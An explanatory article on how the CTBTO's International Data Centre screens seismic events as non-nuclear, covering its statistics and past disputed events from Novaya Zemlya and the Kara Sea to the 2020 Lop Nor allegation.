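With a standard error of 0.2, the reversed rule would keep an event on the list only if the difference exceeded 1.03. The present rule also keeps events with differences between 0.25 and 1.03, including North Korea's 2009 test, which had a difference of 0.93.

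A p-value also doesn't account for how rare nuclear tests are. It indicates how well the measurements fit an explosion but doesn't give the probability that the event was one, so a government that treated "not screened out" as an accusation would nearly always be wrong.

### The error that extra stations cannot remove

This method works only if the standard error is right. Dividing the scatter between stations by the square root of the number of stations is correct only if their errors are independent, and some errors are common to all of them. If the rock around an explosion produces unusually strong surface waves, every station measures a high Ms, and the average of a hundred stations is still too high even though its calculated standard error is small.

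Anderson and Selby therefore split the uncertainty in two. In their model, the value of Ms − mb at each station is the sum of an average for explosions, a model error that is the same at every station, and noise that differs between stations. The test statistic is

Z = [(Ms − mb) − μ] / √(τ² + σ²/n)

where μ is the average of Ms − mb for explosions, τ² is the variance of the model error, σ² is the variance of the station noise and n is the number of stations. A large positive Z means that the surface waves are too strong for an explosion. As n increases, σ²/n shrinks towards zero and τ² stays where it was. Model error includes the effects of unknown depth, local rock, and imperfect corrections for distance and path. These effects are physical and have definite values for each event, but nobody knows the values, so the model treats them as random. Only better corrections or better theory can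 reduce τ².

Anderson and Selby put μ at −1.4, τ² at 0.15 and σ² at 0.1. They used an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 for the 2009 North Korean test, with 27 stations reporting Ms:

Z = (−0.933 + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/27) = 0.467 / 0.392 ≈ 1.19

The p-value is 0.12, so the nuclear test stays on the list. With the commonly used standard error, the p-value was zero, which would have removed a real nuclear explosion from the list. The IDC's live procedure, which used its own stations and an older screening line, had narrowly kept the event.

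The table extends their example to other numbers of stations, keeping the measured difference the same. The last column treats all of the scatter, a variance of 0.25, as station noise. These values are calculated from their formula and constants.

| Stations | Standard error with model error | p-value | p-value if all scatter were station noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
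| 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.39 | 0.12 | less than 0.000001 |

With one station, both methods give the same answer. As stations are added, the wrong method classifies the nuclear test as an earthquake with increasing confidence, and with ten stations it would have screened out the explosion at the 2.5 percent level.

The IDC's present limit seems to include an allowance for model error. Subtracting 1.96 × √0.15 from 1.4, the typical difference for an explosion, gives 0.64, which matches the limit. Whether or not the IDC derived it this way, the match explains why the limit is so far below the typical explosion. The IDC adds its margin for measurement uncertainty separately, which makes it harder to remove an event than if the two errors were combined under one square root. With three stations and the same noise, Anderson and Selby's formula would remove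 events with a difference below 0.56, while the IDC's rule would remove only those below about 0.28.

Anderson and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2011, with a p-value of 0.15. They calibrated their model on 59 Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear tests and 129 earthquakes and mining events from 1964 to 2000, leaving out the 2009 test. They estimated the variances by drawing 5,000 random samples from the 1,906 station readings. They proposed using values near the top of the resulting range, since a larger variance keeps more events on the list.

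Their model assumes that the error varies from event to event, but North Korea's tests give reason to doubt that. For the five tests with an Ms, the magnitudes listed by Graham and Le Bras differ by 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, all below the typical 1.4. If each test had an independent error with a variance of 0.15, an average as low as 0.98 would occur less than one time in a hundred. The error probably depends on the site. If so, 59 explosions from a handful of test sites provide only a handful of independent examples, and the variance for a country testing somewhere new is less certain than it would be if all 59 were independent.

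### When measurements disagree

When an event has several scores, the IDC needs only one positive score to screen it out. Deep earthquakes, like explosions, have a small Ms for their mb, so an event at a depth of 300 km would normally fail the surface-wave test. A reliable depth of 300 km rules out an explosion, so the surface-wave result should not override it.

The drawback is that one positive score removes an event, whatever the other measurements show. Condon and colleagues found that the software sometimes gives an event the surface waves of a larger earthquake, and the false Ms can then produce a positive score. Every additional test also gives a real explosion another chance to be removed by accident. If each test has a 2.5 percent chance of doing so and the tests err independently, the chance is 4.9 percent with two tests and 7.3 percent with three. The actual figure for the depth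 test should be much lower than 2.5 percent, since a nuclear device is at most a few kilometres down and the limit is 10 km.

Statisticians have proposed rules that combine the measurements. In *A Mathematical Statistics Formulation of the Teleseismic Explosion Identification Problem*, Anderson, Fagan and colleagues (2007) converted each discriminant into a p-value under the hypothesis of an explosion, which put kilometres of depth and units of magnitude on one scale. The journal version names four discriminants: depth from arrival times, depth from echoes, mb against Ms, and the direction of the first P movement. They adjusted the p-values to follow a roughly normal distribution and fed them into a classification method that produces one decision from whichever discriminants are available. They demonstrated it on 102 events with an mb between 5 and 6.5, well above the size at which identification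 becomes difficult.

In 2012, Anderson and Selby presented two older and simpler methods to the experts who advise on the IDC's procedures. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from k independent tests:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

If the event is an explosion, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, which must be below 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), where α is the overall error rate the monitor accepts. For two tests and an α of 2.5 percent, this limit is about 1.26 percent.

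The table below applies the methods to three invented events, each with one p-value from surface waves and one from depth. For comparison, it shows the IDC's rule as "remove if either p-value is below 0.025".

| The two p-values | One positive score | Tippett | Fisher (combined p-value) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | Keep | Keep | Remove (0.017) |
| 0.01 and 0.90 | Remove | Remove | Keep (0.051) |
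| 0.02 and 0.90 | Remove | Keep | Keep (0.090) |

Fisher's method removes the event with two moderately earthquake-like measurements, which neither of the others would. It keeps the events where one measurement points strongly to an explosion, so a false Ms would do less damage. But it assumes the tests are independent, and here they may not be. Anderson and Selby note that model error in Ms can include the lack of a correction for depth, in which case a mistake about depth affects both tests. Tippett's method keeps the logic of the present rule and limits how much errors accumulate, but it removes fewer earthquakes.

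As next steps, they listed a trial on IDC data and an assessment of whether either method suited the IDC's mandate. Villagrán and colleagues, whose statistics run to 2024, describe a procedure that still removes an event if any one score is positive. An advantage is that anyone who receives the list can see which measurement led to an event's removal.

### A score that nobody uses

According to Villagrán and colleagues, the IDC decided not to use the P/S score because Working Group B, the committee in which states' experts oversee verification, judged at its 49th session that the score increased the chance of false positives. A false positive here is an explosion with a positive score, which the procedure would wrongly remove, so the term means a missed violation, not a false alarm.

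The score was attractive because the other tests left so much undecided. Fisk, Bottone and McCartor, in *Regional Seismic Event Characterization Using a Bayesian Kriging Approach*, reported in 2000 that depth and mb:Ms removed fewer than half of the presumed earthquakes above mb 3.5. They collected 267 regional records of 160 underground explosions, along with more than 5,300 records of 4,173 presumed earthquakes, and built a P/S test in the form

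λ = (y − μ) / √(u² + v²)

Here y is the event's log₁₀(P/S) minus the value expected from an earthquake at the same place, and μ is the average of y for past explosions. The denominator combines u, the uncertainty of the expected value at that place, with v, the scatter among explosions. The rule removes an event if λ is below −2.576, which should happen to one explosion in 200.

They estimated the expected value by kriging, a method from mining geology that estimates a quantity at one place from measurements at others and gives more weight to the nearer ones. Where the station has recorded no earthquakes nearby, the estimate falls back to the worldwide average and u increases. A larger u moves λ towards zero, so events in regions where the station has little data stay on the list.

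The rule did not remove any of the explosions, but a rule that wrongly removed almost 2 percent of explosions would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 160 attempts. The sample was also geographically uneven. Ninety-nine of the explosions took place in Nevada and were recorded at two stations within about 310 km, while Lop Nor and Novaya Zemlya contributed six each and India one. Fisk and colleagues could map the expected ratio for earthquakes around each station, but they had too few explosions to map theirs, so they used a single worldwide average, μ, for explosions.

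The smaller tests at Novaya Zemlya raised the question of whether an explosion in an untested region would have a ratio near that average. Since one positive score removes an event from the list, a mistake there would mean missing a real explosion. The working group accepted that leaving the score out keeps many earthquakes on the list that could probably be removed using regional records.

### What the screening has produced

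The trial on events from 1996 and 1997 included only two nuclear tests, too few to show how often the rules would remove an explosion. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* also applied the rules to 45 past tests in Nevada and 48 at Semipalatinsk. Even if the rules made no errors on these 93 tests, their true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

Villagrán and colleagues reviewed the 791,820 events that the IDC categorised from 2001 to 2024. They consider the period from 2012 onwards, when the network was nearly complete, the best guide to the procedure's normal results. In that period, the procedure screened out about 32 percent of events, did not consider 35 percent, lacked data for 19 percent, and classed 14 percent as not screened out. Each figure varied by up to five percentage points. The screened bulletin therefore still contains about 68 percent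 of all events, and the procedure has made no judgement on most of them.

The shares have changed over time:

| Year | Screened out | Not considered | Insufficient data | Not screened out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 30.5% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 9.9% |
| 2004 | 40.9% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| 2009 | 35.9% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 34.7% | 29.2% | 26.1% | 10.0% |
| 2012 | 33.9% | 34.0% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
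| 2024 | 29.9% | 37.7% | 18.0% | 14.4% |

As the network grew, it recorded more small events, which raised the share below magnitude 3.5, and it measured more of the larger ones well enough to score them. The share not screened out more than doubled between 2009 and 2010. This was soon after the second North Korean test, which led the IDC to reconsider its mb:Ms line, and a stricter line would raise that share. But a stricter line can't be the whole explanation, because it would move events out of the "screened out" category, which shrank by only 1.2 percentage points. The share with insufficient data fell by 3.1 points in the same year.

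The procedure considers only events above magnitude 3.5, and it now removes about 49 percent of them. Fisk and colleagues reported roughly the same rate in 2000, although the number of stations contributing to the bulletin has since risen from 73 to 208. The additional stations have not raised the rate, partly because they also detect more events that are barely large enough to measure.

From 2012 to 2024 the bulletin contained 469,339 events, and at 14 percent about 66,000 of them, or 14 a day, were not screened out. North Korea carried out the only four declared nuclear tests in those years. By the IDC's magnitudes, all four have differences of 0.9 or more, so the surface-wave rule would have kept them. If they were all among the 66,000, the category held one known test for every 16,000 or so other events. The list is useless for raising an alarm. It does narrow down what an analyst has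 to look at, though by less than the name "screened" implies.

Between mb 3.5 and 4, about 17 percent of events are not cleared by their score. This share rises to about 20 percent between mb 4 and 4.5, because more events have an Ms that can be judged, and falls to about 5 percent among the largest events.

The four rules label an event with no Ms as having insufficient data, whether the nearest stations were out of service or were working and detected no surface waves. The second case is useful evidence about the source. To pass as an earthquake under the IDC's rule, an event of mb 4.5 needs an Ms of at least 3.86. By the standard formula, its surface waves would then move the ground 3,300 km away by about 250 nanometres, many times the background at a quiet site. If good stations there recorded no surface waves, an ordinary shallow earthquake is unlikely, which leaves a deep earthquake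 or an explosion.

Statisticians call such gaps informative missingness, because whether a value is missing depends on what it would have been. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in seismic monitoring, in work that involves Israel's national data centre. The researchers combine data with expert knowledge and require that a person be able to follow how the program reached its answer. This matters for a treaty because one state may have to explain to another why it considers an event suspicious.

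### Few subscribers

States can subscribe to receive the IDC's lists by email as soon as they come out. The full bulletin has 117 subscriptions, the list with categories has 31, and the screened bulletin, the end product of the procedure, has 15. Villagrán and colleagues suggest that users may be less interested in the screened lists.

There are several possible reasons. An analyst in a national data centre, the office that receives IMS data for a government, may want to see every event and apply stricter or looser rules, especially close to home. A subscriber to the list with categories can also produce the screened version by deleting one category, and so doesn't need the third list. And the numbers count only email subscriptions, some held by individual users and some by whole centres, so they are a poor measure of how many people consult the lists on the IDC's website.

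Lack of familiarity with the screening categories may be as important as any of these. Villagrán and colleagues consider screening very important for verifying the treaty, but point out that the IDC's courses for national data centres include no lectures or exercises on the categories. A user who has never learned the rules could easily take "not screened out" for a warning or "insufficient data" for an all-clear, because the list gives a one-line category for each event without explaining it.

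## What became of earlier events whose cause was disputed?

Hardly any of the events that the IDC does not screen out attract attention outside the national data centres. The few that became public disputes mostly happened near a test site or when a government already suspected a test. Seismologists later worked out the cause of some. For others they could only show that a nuclear test was very unlikely, which is often what governments need to know.

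### Two events that NORSAR would not classify

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. Earthquakes are rare there. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes 1997), an essay by a Columbia University seismologist who supported the test ban, puts the area's natural seismic activity slightly below that of a 300 km square centred on New York City. Nobody had detected an earthquake on or near the islands before 1 August 1986, apart from shocks that followed two very large explosions in 1973 and 1974.

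The 1986 event had an mb of 4.3, and attempts to identify it from regional records failed. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, used P waves from distant stations instead and found that it was an earthquake 24 km down, much too deep for a bomb. The identification took three years, but it gave later researchers one event in the area whose cause they knew. The events of the 1990s produced waves at least six times weaker, and few distant stations recorded them.

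On 31 December 1992 NORSAR detected an event of about mb 2.5. Its threshold monitoring system used several seismic arrays to calculate, moment by moment, the largest event that could have gone undetected at the Novaya Zemlya test site. A seismic event there or elsewhere appears as a peak in this limit. Kvaerna and Ringdal (1993) counted only 40 peaks above magnitude 3.0 in four months and traced them all to events elsewhere. The peak at 09:29 GMT on 31 December came from Novaya Zemlya.

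Ryall (1993), *The Novaya Zemlya Event of 31 December 1992 and Seismic Identification Issues*, explains that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the event to try out new identification methods because it resembled the events that might cause concern under a future test ban. Sykes reports that Ryall also thought the magnitude would fit a fully decoupled test of 1 kt. Sykes objects that such a test would need a cavity about 28 metres in radius, 1 km down in salt. No salt domes are known on Novaya Zemlya, and a large cavity in hard rock would probably leak radioactive gas through cracks.

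The location did not settle the cause. NORSAR placed the event about 30 km north-north-east of the test site, with a margin of error that included the site. Another group calculated five positions using different methods and travel-time tables, and two of those positions were more than 23 km apart.

Skorve (1994), in *The 31 December 1992 seismic event on Novaya Zemlya*, examined satellite images of all five positions. Near one he found a bare patch 50 to 60 metres across with what looked like a track leading from it, but he thought a creek, rockfall or avalanche was a more probable cause than human activity. He found nothing suspicious elsewhere. He concluded that the images would have shown facilities like those at the test site, even small ones, but almost nothing finer than about 10 metres. The images he describes date from the summers of 1989 and 1992, before the event, so they could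 have shown preparations for a test but not its after-effects.

A larger event, of mb 3.4, occurred on 13 June 1995, and this time the international system reported it. The prototype IDC used only four stations and placed the event about 100 km west of the islands, with a wide margin of error. ARCESS, a sensitive array in northern Norway, had recorded the event clearly, but a clock fault kept the IDC from retrieving the data.

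NORSAR's *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (1996) added records from two Russian stations, Amderma and Apatity, and recovered the ARCESS data from the array's own storage. The ARCESS arrival times were wrong, but the delay between the P and S waves recorded there was still usable as a check. The new position was near the coast of the northern island, about 55 km from the first one and at least 100 km outside the test site.

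NORSAR then compared the events of 1992 and 1995 with nuclear tests from 1988 and 1990, all recorded at ARCESS. Both small events had much stronger S waves relative to their P waves than the tests did, as earthquakes would. The difference was even clearer at 8–16 Hz than at 4–8 Hz. The two small events also resembled each other.

Despite this, NORSAR called it premature to draw a conclusion. It did not know how much the P/S ratio varies among events of the same kind in that region, so it could not judge whether the difference was meaningful. Kitov and Rozhkov could later estimate this variation from North Korea's tests and aftershocks, but NORSAR had ARCESS recordings of only two explosions and no confirmed earthquakes. The explosions were also two to three magnitude units larger than the unknown events, and size may affect the ratio.

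Surface waves did not help much with the 1995 event either. ARCESS gave an mb of 3.5 and an Ms of 2.4, a difference of 1.1, almost the same as for North Korea's first nuclear test. But the surface waves hardly rose above the noise, and both magnitudes came from one station at a distance where seismologists had not shown that the comparison works. NORSAR thought a reasonable screening rule would pick out this event for closer study.

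Sykes is more confident and calls both events earthquakes. He argues that the date of the 1992 event, New Year's Eve, would be odd for a test. The Soviet Union published information on 42 underground explosions at Novaya Zemlya, and all but two took place between 27 July and 7 November, when the weather allows work. However, a tester who wanted secrecy might choose a season when nobody expected a test. NORSAR (1998) still could not say with confidence whether the 1995 event was an earthquake or an explosion.

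Neither event led to a finding that Russia had broken its moratorium on testing. An even smaller one, of mb 2.4 on 13 January 1996, led to newspaper reports of a suspected Russian test while negotiators were still working on the treaty. It occurred near the 1995 event, more than 200 km from the test site by Sykes's account. According to a later press report that he cites, the American government raised the signal with Moscow and then decided an earthquake had caused it. Sykes did not know the basis for that decision.

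### The Kara Sea, 16 August 1997

The next dispute began eleven months after the treaty opened for signature. At 02:11 GMT on 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. Only three primary stations detected it, and ARCESS, which would have had the best record, was under repair. The prototype IDC still produced an automatic location about an hour later, some 30 km from the best later estimate. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) says that the IDC's initial analysis did not rule out a location on land and found signals similar to those of an explosion.

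The Washington Times reported on 28 August that American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test. According to a report at the time by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, officials said that a seismic event with "explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test site. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, called it an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, about 100 km from the site.

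Sykes reconstructs the reasons for the suspicion and finds each of them weak:

- The P waves began sharply. Earthquakes can also produce sharp P waves at stations that lie in a direction of strong radiation.
- The bulletin gave a depth of zero. The software had set that value because the data could not determine the depth, which is common for small, shallow events.
- One newspaper quoted an estimated yield of 100 to 1,000 tons. The IDC's magnitude of 3.9 came from two stations, uncorrected for the tendency of Scandinavian stations to record unusually strong waves. Sykes calculated 3.25 after a correction, which would mean about 50 tons.
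- Satellites had seen trucks, helicopters and cables at the test site. Russia said that it was working on subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows them.

By the time the story appeared, the location was no longer in serious doubt. NORSAR and the Kola Regional Seismological Centre in Russia had located the event separately, using the Finnish national network and other stations outside the treaty system, and their results agreed closely. On 21 August Frode Ringdal of NORSAR faxed the Pentagon office in charge of test-ban monitoring, placing the event offshore and at least 100 km from the test site. On 4 September the US Air Force's monitoring centre put it about 130 km from the site and judged that it was probably an earthquake.

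Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, argued that the location was enough to identify the event. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and nobody had seen the drilling operation that a test below the seabed would need. They added evidence from Kevo, a Finnish station near ARCESS that had also recorded Soviet tests. The event's P/S ratio at Kevo was lower than those of the tests. The gap between its P and S waves was also about eight seconds longer than for a nuclear test, which on its own showed that the event was farther from Kevo than the test site.

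NORSAR searched for aftershocks, which it considered perhaps the best sign of an earthquake. Its analysts inspected the Spitsbergen array's records by eye and found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little over four hours after the first. The Amderma station had recorded very similar waveforms for both. The second event was too small to meet the IDC's rules for its bulletin. Richards and Kim took it as further evidence that the first event was an earthquake, because small explosions at Novaya Zemlya would not have detectable aftershocks. NORSAR found no other aftershocks in the following two weeks.

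Officials in Washington were still calling the event unresolved in late September, when President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate. The official verdict came on 4 November, 80 days after the event. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that a panel of four outside experts judged the event almost certainly unconnected with the work at the test site, and not nuclear. The panel also said the seismic data were not enough to tell with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

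Sykes blamed opponents of the treaty in the Defense Department for leaking outdated and misleading information. He had evidence that the location reached the Pentagon a week before the story, but the motive is his inference. He also wrote that experts in four countries, including Norway, agreed that the event was an earthquake. NORSAR was more cautious in its published account. It found no evidence of an explosion and no surface waves, considered the P/S ratio inconclusive, and wrote that the location suggested an earthquake without proving one. The American panel's view of the cause was therefore close to that of NORSAR, which had some of the best data. The government was slow on the simpler point that the event had not happened at the test site.

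### How the Kara Sea event became an earthquake

The argument over P/S ratios continued. In *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999) compared recordings of a 1977 Soviet test across the NORSAR array, whose sensors are spread over up to 100 km. In the 1–3 Hz band, the test's P/S ratio varied by about a factor of ten from sensor to sensor. They also found that two Soviet tests of different sizes differed at NORSAR at least as much as the Kara Sea event and a test differed at the Kevo station.

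They admitted that the Kevo comparison used higher frequencies, where the ratio is steadier. But at 3–8 Hz, two mining explosions near Vorkuta, recorded at Amderma, had ratios so far apart that the ratios for both Kara Sea events fell between them. Kim and colleagues later disputed the broader claim that small explosions have lower ratios than large ones. Even if they are right, the two blasts from the same mining region still had very different ratios.

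Ringdal and Kremenetskaya also pointed out that, assuming a depth of zero, the larger Kara Sea event began almost exactly on a full minute, as did an event off Novaya Zemlya in February 1995. People often schedule explosions to start on a full minute. A randomly timed event starts within a second of one about once in 30 times, so the chance of two such cases among the eight events that NORSAR lists for 1980 to 2002 is about 3 percent. But nobody had proposed this test before seeing the times, the second Kara Sea event did not fit the pattern, and a source 20 km down would have started a second or two later than one at the surface. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya drew no conclusion from the timing and left the cause of both Kara Sea events unresolved.

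The depth eventually provided the best evidence. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, reread the arrival times on every record they could obtain and kept 23 P readings and 13 S readings from 23 stations. They rejected an S wave that the IDC had listed for a Russian station because they could not find it in the record. Standard Earth models fitted the data poorly, but two regional models with different S-wave speeds fitted much better. One was for waves travelling to Scandinavia and the other for waves travelling to Spitsbergen and Siberia.

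The depth estimate depended on readings from Amderma, a little over 300 km from the event. When Schweitzer and Kennett left out either its P or its S reading, they could not determine the depth. With both, they got about 20 km, and the answer was nearly the same whether they started the search at 0, 10, 20 or 30 km. They concluded that the event could not be shallower than 10 km. The records also lacked the regular pulses of a collapsing gas bubble, which was another reason to think an underwater blast unlikely.

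A NORSAR study of the same period shows why this result needs care. In *Research in Regional Seismic Monitoring*, Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues varied the arrival times of several Arctic events by the one or two seconds that an analyst might misjudge, and calculated the depth for every combination. They could not exclude a depth of zero for any event except one known earthquake in Norway, and noted that the answer depends heavily on the assumed ratio of P-wave to S-wave speed. Ten years later, Schweitzer and Kennett (2007) were still cautious in *Comparison of Location Procedures*, calling the event "most likely an earthquake" at a depth of about 10 to 30 km. Even that depth would be too shallow for the IDC's screening rule on arrival times.

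### May 2010: radioactive traces and a tiny seismic event

The most difficult of these disputes began in May 2010, when monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea. In 2012 the Swedish radionuclide specialist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that the traces were consistent with a very small nuclear test around 11 May. Nobody had found a seismic signal from such a test.

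Zhang and Wen (2015) found a tiny seismic event that occurred near the North Korean test site on 12 May 2010, and identified it as a nuclear explosion with a yield of a few tons. Kim, Richards, Schaff and Koch (2017) examined the same event and found that its P/S ratios were more like those of earthquakes than those of explosions.

Experts could disagree because the event was only about magnitude 1.5, far smaller than any in the Novaya Zemlya disputes. Its signals were weak even at the nearest stations, so the P/S ratio depended on which stations and frequencies a researcher trusted. The link between the xenon and the seismic event was also weak. Wind calculations can trace xenon to a region and a period of some days, but not to a particular tunnel and minute. A search for very small events over several days may find one unrelated to the xenon.

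If the seismic event was an earthquake, the xenon still needs an explanation. A small explosion in a cavity might have released xenon without a detectable seismic signal, but reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. The seismic finding therefore removed one piece of evidence for a test but did not settle whether one took place.

### Punggye-ri after 2017, and a rumour about Iran

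North Korea's sixth test, on 3 September 2017, was unmistakable, but smaller events followed it, beginning with the collapse eight minutes later.

Another event, of about magnitude 3.5, occurred near the site on 23 September. China's earthquake agency first reported it at a depth of zero and called it a suspected explosion, while South Korea's weather agency considered it natural. China changed its assessment the next day. Kitov and Rozhkov used P/S ratios to distinguish this and other aftershocks from the tests. They had local reference events of the kind that NORSAR had lacked at Novaya Zemlya.

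*North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot* (Metcalfe, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that found almost 1,400 earthquakes between 2008 and 2025 at Mount Mantap, the mountain above the test tunnels. The earthquakes have become stronger and more frequent since the 2017 test. Kwang-Hee Kim of Pusan National University, one of the study's researchers, attributes this to repeated explosions that damaged the rock and changed the stress on existing faults. A test normally causes small earthquakes for some weeks, but at Mount Mantap they have continued for years. The researchers warn that this may make it harder to tell explosion-related events from tectonic ones.

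If North Korea tested at Punggye-ri again, the many aftershocks there could hide a small explosion. They could also help identify it, at least if it were strong enough to measure at high frequencies. Anyone with the Chinese and South Korean station records and satellite images that Kim and his colleagues used has many local earthquakes to compare it with.

On 5 October 2024, an earthquake of about magnitude 4.5 shook Iran's Semnan province, days after Iran had fired missiles at Israel. The political tension, rather than any feature of the seismic waves, led people on social media to claim that it was a nuclear test. Seismologists who analysed the records found slip on a fault. The seismic question was much easier than the one about the Kara Sea because an event of this size leaves clear signals at many stations.

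### What settled the cases

The table separates two questions that the public disputes often confused: whether the event was a nuclear test, and what its cause was.

| Event | Nuclear test? | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Novaya Zemlya, 1 August 1986 | Ruled out by depth, published after 3 years | Earthquake |
| Novaya Zemlya, 31 December 1992 | No evidence of one | Earthquake according to Sykes, open according to NORSAR |
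| Novaya Zemlya, 13 June 1995 | No evidence of one, and at least 100 km from the test site | Earthquake according to Sykes, open according to NORSAR |
| Kara Sea, 16 August 1997 | Made very unlikely by location within 5 days, officially rejected after 80 | Most likely an earthquake, published after 5 to 10 years |
| North Korea, 12 May 2010 | Disputed | Disputed, xenon not explained |
| Punggye-ri, 23 September 2017 | Claim withdrawn after a day | Small earthquake |
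| Iran, 5 October 2024 | Ruled out by source analysis | Earthquake |

Locating the events more precisely did the most to end suspicion, and did so fastest. This method is especially useful because it needs only arrival times, which can be measured in weak records where amplitude ratios cannot. It worked in 1995 and 1997 because the events were far from the test site. The 1992 event was only about 30 km away, and errors in travel times were large enough to keep the question open.

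The positions of the additional stations mattered more than their number. ARCESS was unusable for location in 1995 and out of service in 1997, so the international system lacked its best station for Novaya Zemlya both times. National stations replaced it. NORSAR wrote in 1997 that most of their data were available almost at once, but collecting them took time because nobody had set up a procedure. Amderma's records of the Kara Sea event, which were essential for estimating its depth, reached the Kola centre only weeks later.

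Afterwards, it was hardest to find data from known events for comparison. Several suitable events had happened around Novaya Zemlya: small nuclear tests in 1977 and 1984, chemical explosions in 1978 and 1987, and an earthquake in 1986. But Ringdal and Kremenetskaya knew of no digital recording of any of them made within about 1,300 km, because most of the regional arrays were built later. NORSAR and Sykes both proposed filling the gap by setting off chemical explosions in the area, announced in advance. Sykes wanted foreign observers present so that the explosions would not cause alarm.

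A second kind of evidence helped in some cases and misled in others. Skorve's satellite images made a secret test in 1992 less plausible. In 1997, images of activity at the test site made an unrelated earthquake look like a test, and in 2010 the xenon raised a suspicion that seismology could not remove. A match between two sources means little unless it would be rare by chance. NORSAR recorded six separate natural or unexplained disturbances around Novaya Zemlya from the end of 1992 to early 2002, counting the two Kara Sea events as one. If satellites saw unusual activity at the site for three months of every year, the chance that at least one of the six would fall in such a period would be more than 80 percent. The coincidence that American officials saw in 1997 was likely to happen sooner or later.

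Ringdal and colleagues recommended that the IDC not screen out any event in the region, because events of magnitude 2.5 or more occur there less than once a year and analysts could study each one properly. The same approach would not work at Mount Mantap, where the *Science* study found an average of nearly 80 earthquakes a year.

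## Why could nobody settle the event of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nor?

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He was speaking at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the test-ban treaty. The signal from the 2020 event was about as weak as the one from Novaya Zemlya on New Year's Eve 1992, and it also came from near a test site. NORSAR declined to classify either event.

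### The allegation and the denial

The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) contains the full speech. DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but gave no time, location, magnitude or yield. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before the speech. DiNanno presented the accusation as an explanation for President Trump's October 2025 order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

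*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. An American report of August 2019 had said only that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. On 11 February 2026 Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the accusation completely groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

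Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details in a talk in Washington on 17 February. He cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, recorded by an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the test site. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. Yeaw would not say how large the test had been or whether the United States had any other intelligence.

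Six days later in Geneva, he presented what he called new, declassified details, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). His wording was now more cautious. Newsday quotes him as calling the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes.

### Two statements from Vienna

The CTBTO responded to the accusation on the day of DiNanno's speech with *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Floyd said that the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. According to a statement on China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's words on 11 February as full proof that the accusation was groundless.

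On 17 February the CTBTO said in a second statement that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so Floyd said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only in the second statement, and suggests that the American government and the CTBTO may have been in contact. A simpler possible reason is that DiNanno had given only a date, while Yeaw's talk gave a time. Anyone who had looked up the date in the Reviewed Event Bulletin would have found nothing suspicious. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that the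 bulletin has only one event in the wider region that day, of mb 3.87 at 10:38. The bulletin could include the 09:18 signals only if three primary stations had recorded them.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but the first was easy to misread. The ambassador took it to mean that the data had cleared China, but the network had only recorded two signals that were too weak to judge. The IDC would class an event of magnitude 2.75 as "not considered", which is very different from "screened out".

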